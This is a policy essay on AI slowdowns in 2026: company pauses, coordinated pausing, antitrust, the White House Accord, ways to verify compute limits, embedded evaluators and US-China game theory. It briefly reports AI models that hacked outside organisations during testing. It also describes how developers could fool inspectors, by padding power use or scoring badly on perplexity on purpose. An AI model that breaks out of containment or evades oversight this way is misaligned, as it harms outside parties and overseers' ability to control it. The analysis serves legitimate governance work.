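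| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training and new product features | Other training | Several weeks | Anthropic | About 150 product engineers moved |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Security testing | 11 days at most | OpenAI | "A real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Work on GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.2 came out in November | Anyone | None given |
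| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Anthropic | No figure |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | Safety, security and alignment work | 14 days for each such model | Anthropic | No figure |

Anyone could see that a model wasn't on general sale, but the public has only the company's word for the training pauses and the 14-day wait. Holding back a release also does little to slow AI research if the company can still use the model itself.

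The training pauses were small, by a rough calculation. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 7 percent in 11 days and 30 percent in six weeks. Task length would more than double in the four months that Anthropic held back Mythos. A developer that stopped training for six weeks would give up at most that 30 percent, and less if it kept doing useful research during the pause.

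### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker promise to hold back such a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (policy quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

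The argument is reasonable for a company that is sure to lose its place. But under the new rule, Anthropic is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is also when its rivals have the least time to be careful. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

OpenAI has a similar exception. Rodriguez points out that the company changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. With exceptions like these, one careless release can give other companies a reason to lower their own standards.

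Still, nearly all of Anthropic's delays came after it withdrew the promise, so a company can evidently pause without a binding commitment when it thinks it can bear the consequences. The cases are much weaker evidence of what it would do if it couldn't bear them.

### A race to the top

In the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, competition improves safety in three ways:

- A company publishes a safety technique, and its rivals adopt it.
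- Good practices attract talented staff, so other companies copy them in order to recruit.
- Detailed public analysis of risks helps society supervise the whole industry.

Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but that others can also do it.

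Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic made the same promise in September. That promise was fairly easy to match, however, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. Matching a six-week delay would set a rival back six weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that job candidates may praise a practice partly because they want Anthropic to hire them, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters. He also says that evaluators haven't received all the access the companies promised.

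Companies face constant pressure not to hold back. Rodriguez writes that each week a company waits, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown in August with Meta's speedup.

How hard this pressure is to overcome depends on what the companies want. If each would gladly slow down once it knew the others were doing so, they would mainly need reliable information about one another. If each would rather go ahead while the others waited, someone would also have to punish companies that didn't slow down. OpenAI's leaders describe the first situation when they complain of making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies keep comparable standards. But a company that secretly hoped to get ahead would have good reason to make the same complaint.

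### Pausing together

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a way for companies to pause together. The scheme that Alaga and Schuett set out in *Coordinated pausing* has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and publishes no related research.
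3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer secures the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. The others take corresponding measures where they need to.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety standard, which could be higher than the standard that triggered the pause.

This pause would begin only after a model failed a test, unlike the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested the same year. Alaga and Schuett don't say what result should count as a failure, and admit that this is among the hardest parts. Companies will stop work for no good reason if the standard is too strict, and a dangerous model will pass if it's too loose.

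They describe four versions of the scheme, with different people in charge.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, though the public may apply pressure | Each developer | Any company can ignore it |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, through agreed penalties | The developers together | A company can pay the penalty and go on |
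| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Law | A regulator | The regulator | Legislators have to pass it |

Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor offers the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They expect companies to join only if their main competitors do. If companies used different auditors, a company that was behind might welcome a failed test, because the pause would give it time to catch up.

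Events in the summer of 2026 went very differently. KTVU lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google hacked outside organisations. These were failures of behaviour or containment during tests rather than failed capability tests, but they raised the same question of whether rivals with similar models should stop too. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own measures. Google disclosed only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The GovAI scheme would require a developer to tell its rivals about a failed test much sooner.

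### The antitrust problem

Any company may slow down on its own, but if several agree to do so, they risk breaking US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

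Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could instead make a separate agreement with a third party, such as an auditor or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They imagine that this would avoid antitrust problems, but stress that they aren't antitrust experts. It might not, because courts have sometimes treated separate agreements with one middleman as a conspiracy between competitors.

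The antitrust waiver that Amodei requested in September (discussed in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*) would be safer. But a reliable waiver would probably have to come from Congress, since private parties can sue under antitrust law even if the government decides not to. Companies may therefore need a law even if they want to hold back together voluntarily.

### What the White House Accord requires

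On 29 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text. Each company agreed to four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems
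- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of the four requires a company to delay a training run or a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord isn't a law and doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies signed it voluntarily, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

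The accord might have some indirect legal effect. US law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a company that falsely advertised its compliance could face a lawsuit. The lawsuit would punish the false claim but wouldn't force the company to slow down.

The accord could also make a later law easier to pass. The signatories agreed to meet and develop common standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. If the companies have already hired auditors and set up board committees, Congress can require what they already do. But the accord gives companies no practice in slowing down, so Congress would have little to build on if it wanted to require a slowdown.

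### Do delays that nobody can see cost anything?

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't believe Anthropic's June statement was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). He thinks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep going at full speed.

Tech Trenches makes a more detailed case against the six-week delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November, and nobody outside will see when training starts. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models came out ten days before the company's shares began trading on 19 November. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and hasn't said that anyone will check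 what its staff do with a new model during that time.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning it publicised the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show whether investors thought the delay would cost the company much.

The timing also gives some support to Anthropic's account. The company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and told investors in the same document that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The company may also have wanted good publicity, but that wouldn't mean the delay didn't happen.

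OpenAI and Anthropic both say their restraint has been expensive. OpenAI wants common standards partly so that careful companies don't fall behind. Amodei accepts much of the sceptics' argument, including that self-regulation isn't enough, but treats Anthropic's delays as first steps towards a law.

Neither company has published enough to show how much its delays hurt it. The delays were probably real but too short to threaten either company's position much. Holding back Mythos is the most likely exception. Amodei says it used up much of a lead, but he is also the source for how large that lead was.

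### What would settle it

A convincing test of voluntary restraint would begin before the pause, when the company would give an outside evaluator its training schedule, a list of the work it planned to stop, and its conditions for starting again. The evaluator would be able to confirm that the work had stopped, and would publish the result without needing the company's approval. If a rival then released a clearly better model and the company still waited until it met its own conditions, outsiders would know that it had put safety ahead of its lead.

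Anthropic may soon face part of this test, since it has promised to extend its delay if its security isn't good enough in January. An extension would be good evidence that companies can hold back without a law if a competitor had overtaken Anthropic by then and evaluators confirmed that pretraining hadn't begun. If Anthropic starts in January instead, it may have met its standard or given in to pressure, and outsiders could tell which only if they knew the standard. If it restarted early because a rival had moved ahead, that would be strong evidence that companies need a law.

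Even a successful test at Anthropic would show only that one leading company could hold back. Most of the pauses in 2026 came from two leading companies, which could give up some of their lead. Evidence that the industry can manage without a law would also require companies that are behind to slow down when a leader's model failed a test, giving up a chance to overtake the leader.

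## Can a slowdown be checked?

An evaluator working inside Anthropic could confirm fairly easily that pretraining hadn't begun. Checking a company or government that wants to cheat is much harder. An inspector would have to establish where the chips are, what they are running, and whether the resulting model crosses the agreed limit. Even with perfect records from one data centre, the inspector could still miss a violation at another that the owner has kept secret.

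*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 ways to check compliance and sorts them into six layers. Inspectors would need to use several methods at once, because each one misses something. IFP judges that none of the technical methods is mature and most of the promising ones aren't yet working prototypes.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would work much like a car registry. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and buyer. Owners would report where they install each chip and when they sell or scrap it, and inspectors would visit to check the installed chips against the registry. This is feasible because very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. MIRI calls chip monitoring very promising for this reason, but warns that it will become much less promising if the supply chain expands before monitoring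 begins.

A chip registry fails if some chips never get onto it. Owners bought many of today's chips before a registry existed, smugglers can move others through third countries, and a state with its own factories could leave out part of their output. Even if inspectors account for 99 percent of a country's million advanced chips, the remaining 10,000 are enough to train, in about four months, a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the American state laws. Manufacturers already keep sales records, so a registry of new chips could start fairly soon, but tracing the old ones would take much longer.

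Timing a chip's replies is one way to check its location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives over fibre after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, since the signal had to travel both ways. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make a distant chip look near.

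The result identifies the chip's region but not its building, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing. Someone who extracted the secret key could also answer from a different device. The timing is simple, but it is much harder to protect the key from a state that has the chip in its own laboratory.

### Seeing what the chips are running

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the racks and trace the cables. The network between chips is a useful clue because a large training run needs thousands of them to constantly exchange results. Between visits, inspectors could rely on meters. IFP describes ones that record a little information, such as power draw, from which inspectors could infer the type of work without seeing any of the data.

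In a big training run, chips tend to compute and pause together, so power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. When chips serve customers, power use follows demand, which is less regular. But an operator could hide the training pattern by filling the pauses with pointless calculations. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers even when the operator isn't hiding anything, because the model spends much of its training producing answers.

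Training records allow a closer check, which could work like this:

1. During the run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that nobody can swap the copy later without being noticed.
2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats each stretch from the saved copy, using the recorded data.
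4. If the result doesn't match the next saved copy, the record is probably false or incomplete.

The inspectors never need to see the model or the data. However, chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so two runs of the same computation can give slightly different results, and a developer could try to hide cheating within the permitted difference. The records also cover only the work that the developer declared. Inspectors would have to compare that work with everything the chips could have done in that time. One proposal in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to use analogue sensors on the chips for this comparison.

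Chips could also report on themselves. Nvidia's Confidential Computing software already offers some protection of this kind, but IFP says an agreement would need more robust versions. Another idea is to use an AI system as an inspector. It would read a company's secret files, answer only a question such as whether the company broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, which would be difficult when the agreement exists because people don't fully trust AI.

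### How better methods shrink the target

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia B200, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large runs typically achieve perhaps 40 percent of the maximum, so each chip contributes roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives

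chips × days = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 1.16 million

A developer could therefore finish in 100 days with about 11,600 chips, or in 50 days with twice as many. The table shows how the 100-day run changes as better methods reduce the operations needed for the same capability. It is based on 2 kilowatts per chip, including power for cooling and other equipment.

| | Today's methods | Ten times as efficient | A hundred times as efficient |
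|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Chips for 100 days | 11,600 | 1,160 | 116 |
| Racks of 72 chips | About 160 | About 16 | 2 |
| Power | 23 megawatts | 2.3 megawatts | 0.23 megawatts |

The run in the left column needs a purpose-built data centre with a large power supply. The one in the middle could fit in an ordinary commercial building, and the one on the right in a large room. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, they become ten times as efficient in just over two years, or in about one year if AI doubled the pace of discovery.

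As AI training becomes more efficient, inspectors could lower the legal limit on computing power, but they would then have to watch many more sites, most of them run by people with no interest in frontier AI. Spot checks would also become less likely to catch a forbidden run. Suppose inspectors divide a data centre's work into segments and repeat a random 1 percent of them. If a forbidden run takes up 500 segments, the chance that they pick at least one is over 99 percent. If a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the run to 50 segments, the chance falls to about 40 percent. To get back to 99 percent, inspectors would have to repeat about a tenth of all the work.

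MIRI proposes restricting research into better AI methods and the publication of that research. The alternative is to measure the trained model instead of the chips used to train it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity for this. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

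If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 40 percent, their product is 0.04. The fourth root of 0.04 is about 0.447, the model's typical probability for each token. Perplexity is one divided by that, or 2.24, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 2.24 equally likely options. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is 0.80. If a better model gave the first two tokens 60 and 30 percent and the others the same probabilities as before, its perplexity would be 2.04 and its log-perplexity 0.71.

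Differences of this size can matter a lot. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems at 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it improves when a developer finds a better pretraining method, even with the same number of chips. Developers can also measure it repeatedly during a run and estimate a large run's final score from smaller runs. An inspector could therefore stop a run before it crossed the limit, whereas many tests of dangerous capabilities require a finished model.

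Scores from different companies are hard to compare, though. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so another company's model would be predicting code from an unfamiliar codebase. Diario TI adds that outsiders can't verify scores based on a private dataset.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one company's software cuts the passage into 25 tokens and the other's cuts it into 20, the first model's loss per token is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00, so the second looks much weaker. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models the same score. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission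 to use OpenAI's test data.

Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes current models useful. A model that reasons at length before it answers can solve far harder problems, but its perplexity doesn't change. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released nearly three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Pachocki admits this weakness.

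The lowest achievable perplexity is also unknown. No model can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki expects that as models approach the limit, ever smaller drops in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. A rule that allowed an improvement of 0.05 at each step might therefore permit a larger jump in ability each time.

If perplexity became a legal limit, developers would also have a reason to score badly. A company could leave most code out of pretraining, pass a test based on code, and add the code later. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing several kinds of fresh text after training and repeating the test on the finished model.

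### What embedded evaluators can see

A perplexity score or a training record is more believable if an outsider has watched the company produce it. Anthropic and OpenAI have differed considerably in how far they have kept September's promise of employee-like access.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

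Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much stronger. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish and can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Less trusted evaluators get weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

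OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, Transluce builds tools for investigating how AI behaves, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI told assessors they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

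| Assessor | Length | Subject | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six people | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
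| Goodfire | Not announced | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms of OpenAI's pilots with outside evaluators have some value. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's staff can publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and that OpenAI intends to give them broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027.

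Even so, Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is nothing like an employee's access. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and none is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. If OpenAI announced another pause, none of them would have a clear mandate to confirm it. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover Anthropic's practices, so METR is better placed to check the 14-day wait.

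Access also isn't enough if evaluators have too little time. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), from Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An evaluator who depends on AI to read the records may overlook the same things as the company's own monitors.

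### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Employees can report things that instruments can't detect, such as an undeclared project or an order to mislabel a training run. Secrecy is harder to keep when many people know. If each of 200 people on a forbidden project had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 percent. AI that automates research would weaken this safeguard, because a developer could run a large secret project with a small, carefully chosen staff.

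How likely someone is to speak up depends on what happened to the last person who did. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks this could discourage others whether or not the dismissals were justified. Legal protection can help in a democracy, but it helps much less in a state that treats disclosure as espionage.

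Intelligence agencies can monitor a slowdown without the other side's permission. They can look for data centres in satellite and infrared images, intercept communications, recruit informants and follow shipments of chips. IFP thinks they would have to do much of the monitoring if governments made a deal before better tools were ready, and wants them to track compute much as they track nuclear material. These methods exist today but would work best against large sites, such as a 23-megawatt data centre, which gives off a lot of heat. Two racks in an office building wouldn't stand out. An agency may also be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its source.

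### Limits on using AI for research

Most of these methods suit a large training run, which uses thousands of connected chips for weeks. Amodei's proposed wait is harder to check because a company could keep running the new model for other purposes. The same model on the same chips could switch from helping a customer write software to improving its own successor, with little change in power use.

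Running the agents can take little compute, too. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion parameters and each agent writes 100 tokens a second, an agent needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. A chip that manages 10¹⁴ useful operations a second on this less efficient kind of work can run five agents, so 200 chips can run a thousand. That is under 2 percent of the chips in the 100-day training run above. The agents' experiments would probably need far more compute, so inspectors might do better to limit the compute available for experiments than to look for the agents.

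To enforce a limit on AI agents, someone would have to read their instructions. This would expose trade secrets and customers' data, and it might still not show whether the work was allowed, because safety work and capability work overlap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that methods for checking training could extend to large-scale use of models, but that, as with training, inspectors would need repeatable results and somewhere safe to store sensitive data. Even a complete record of an agent's work wouldn't show what its owner intended to do with the result.

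A rule could instead limit how much AI speeds up research overall, but nobody can measure that precisely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up on its own benchmark index ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. If the law had set the limit at double the earlier rate, METR couldn't have said whether Anthropic was complying. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves even with internal data. States that distrusted each other would have less data and more reason to dispute it.

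Checking is easier if the new model runs only on a short list of servers that record every request. Embedded evaluators could then sample the records during the wait. But they would miss a copy running elsewhere, so the rule would still depend on good security and a reliable count of the chips.

### Demonstrations that would settle it

The most useful tests would let people try to cheat. IFP proposes a competition in which each team gets full control of a small cluster, runs real AI workloads on it, and signs mock agreements with the other teams. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for developing the tools perhaps tens of millions, but developers spend far more on training. The US government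 has done similar work before through Project Vela, which developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was keeping the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

The organisers should publish how often inspectors accused an honest team as well as how often they missed a cheat. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centres every week and 1 percent of the checks raised a false alarm, they would have to investigate about ten innocent sites a week. Governments might soon ignore the alarms.

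IFP would follow the competition with a pilot data centre that combines all the methods, and would invite intelligence agencies to try to defeat them. If the attackers failed and the centre could train and run frontier models at a reasonable cost, companies would find it much harder to argue that inspection is impractical.

Perplexity needs a different test. An outside body could score models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same fresh text, adjust for how each model splits text into tokens, and then test what each can do when it reasons at length. If models with equal scores had very different abilities, perplexity could serve only as an early warning, and the limit would have to be based on something else.

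Anthropic could test embedded evaluation during its next 14-day wait. Its leaders would secretly ask a few employees to stage a harmless breach, such as a dummy project labelled as safety work that appears to use the new model to improve a future one. If METR's six researchers found it among the real projects, outsiders would not have to rely only on Anthropic's promise to wait. If they missed it, Anthropic would know what further access they needed.

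None of these trials would show that inspectors can find a data centre they don't know about. To test that, a government would have to hide clusters of different sizes around its own territory and challenge another agency to find them, using only the information it would have about a foreign country. If the searchers reliably found 10,000 chips but not 1,000, negotiators would know how large a secret project could be, and could set the limit above what a project of that size could reach. Governments would have to repeat the exercise as training methods improved. Companies that already know where one another's main data centres are could start with a simpler agreement, once a serious attempt to falsify meter readings and training records had failed.

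## Would the United States and China both hold back?

Inspectors can only check an agreement that governments have chosen to make. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so these two governments matter far more than any others. Both might gain from slowing down together, but each fears doing so alone.

### Two versions of the race

In a simple model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, each government either holds back or races towards superintelligence. The scores below are invented. Higher is better, and the American score comes first.

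| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these scores, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't help, because each side still does better by breaking its promise.

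The 4 assumes that the winner keeps control of what it builds. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 4 and losing control of one costs 6. If the chance of losing control is 10 percent, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, no better than holding back together. If the chance is 20 percent, racing alone is worth only 2, and the scores become:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
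| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would still race if it expected the other to race. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above one half.

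The United States and China would both hold back only if both feared losing control of AI. If Chinese leaders took the risk seriously and American leaders didn't, the United States would race regardless of what China did. China would know this and race too.

These scores also leave out the harm that one country's accident would do to the other. If being left behind is worth −2 because the winner's AI might kill people everywhere, each side should hold back only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other will too. But if racing together is also worth −2, racing is never the better choice. This second case is close to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think everyone dies whichever country builds superintelligence.

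### How inspection changes the scores

Inspection can help even if neither government fears losing control. If inspectors catch one side cheating early enough for the other to start racing too, both get 1. The cheating side loses its prize, and the honest side avoids the 0. The table shows how much trust each side needs before holding back becomes the better choice.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed in the prisoner's dilemma | Trust needed in the stag hunt |
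|---|---|---|
| 0% | No amount is enough | More than 50% |
| 30% | No amount is enough | More than 35% |
| 60% | More than 33% | More than 20% |
| 90% | More than 6% | More than 5% |

Inspectors therefore don't have to be perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement becomes possible once they have more than a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat. Good inspection can also partly make up for disagreement about the danger, which is useful because governments may find it easier to agree on how to count chips than on how likely extinction is.

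Mutual restraint depends on catching cheating in time, though. If AI speeds up research so much that nobody can make up a head start of a few months, finding a secret data centre after a year is too late.

Trump talks as if the race were a prisoner's dilemma. "But whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters in November, using his preferred term, "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Xi prefers to describe two runners who keep catching up with each other, as opposed to a wrestling match that one side has to lose, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development under human control’*. Neither remark is good evidence of what the two men believe, because a country that is ahead has a reason to talk about winning and one that is behind has a reason to ask for a friendlier race.

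### What the two governments have agreed

In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's official news agency Xinhua, matches on both points the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

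A channel like this could help even if neither country slows down. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese company, a quick message might stop the Chinese government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026) that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

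On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help each side understand the dangers and might bring their beliefs closer together, but it wouldn't oblige either to hold a model back.

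The best-known result of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, was a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. This promise is much less well documented, since it rests on Bessent's word. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting mentions only a broader appeal by Xi for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

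A narrower promise from 2024 is better documented. When Biden met Xi in Peru that November, a White House statement said both leaders affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

| Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | White House statement and Chinese summary |
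| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Published accounts from both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Published accounts from both governments |
| Memorandum on preventing military crises, September 2026 | Chinese Foreign Ministry statement that the two sides had agreed to sign one |
| Humans involved in military decisions made with AI, November 2026 | Bessent's television interview |
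| Some minimal limits on AI, November 2026 | Trump's remarks to reporters |

None of these is a signed agreement to limit AI. The memorandum described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* concerns communication between the two armed forces. When NBC asked Trump what the "minimal" limits were, he said the leaders hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong report *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026).

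The military understanding would need definitions too. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is technically involved, but may not have time to assess it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

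Trump's position has softened a little. On the day of the September talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In November he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. His administration still appears to be racing China. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

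### What China says it wants

Xi has been fairly consistent. At the White House in September, he said the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should play to its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He wanted to continue the dialogue, prevent people from misusing AI and keep the technology under human control, Xinhua reported. He was probably referring partly to American chip controls when he spoke of guarding against each other.

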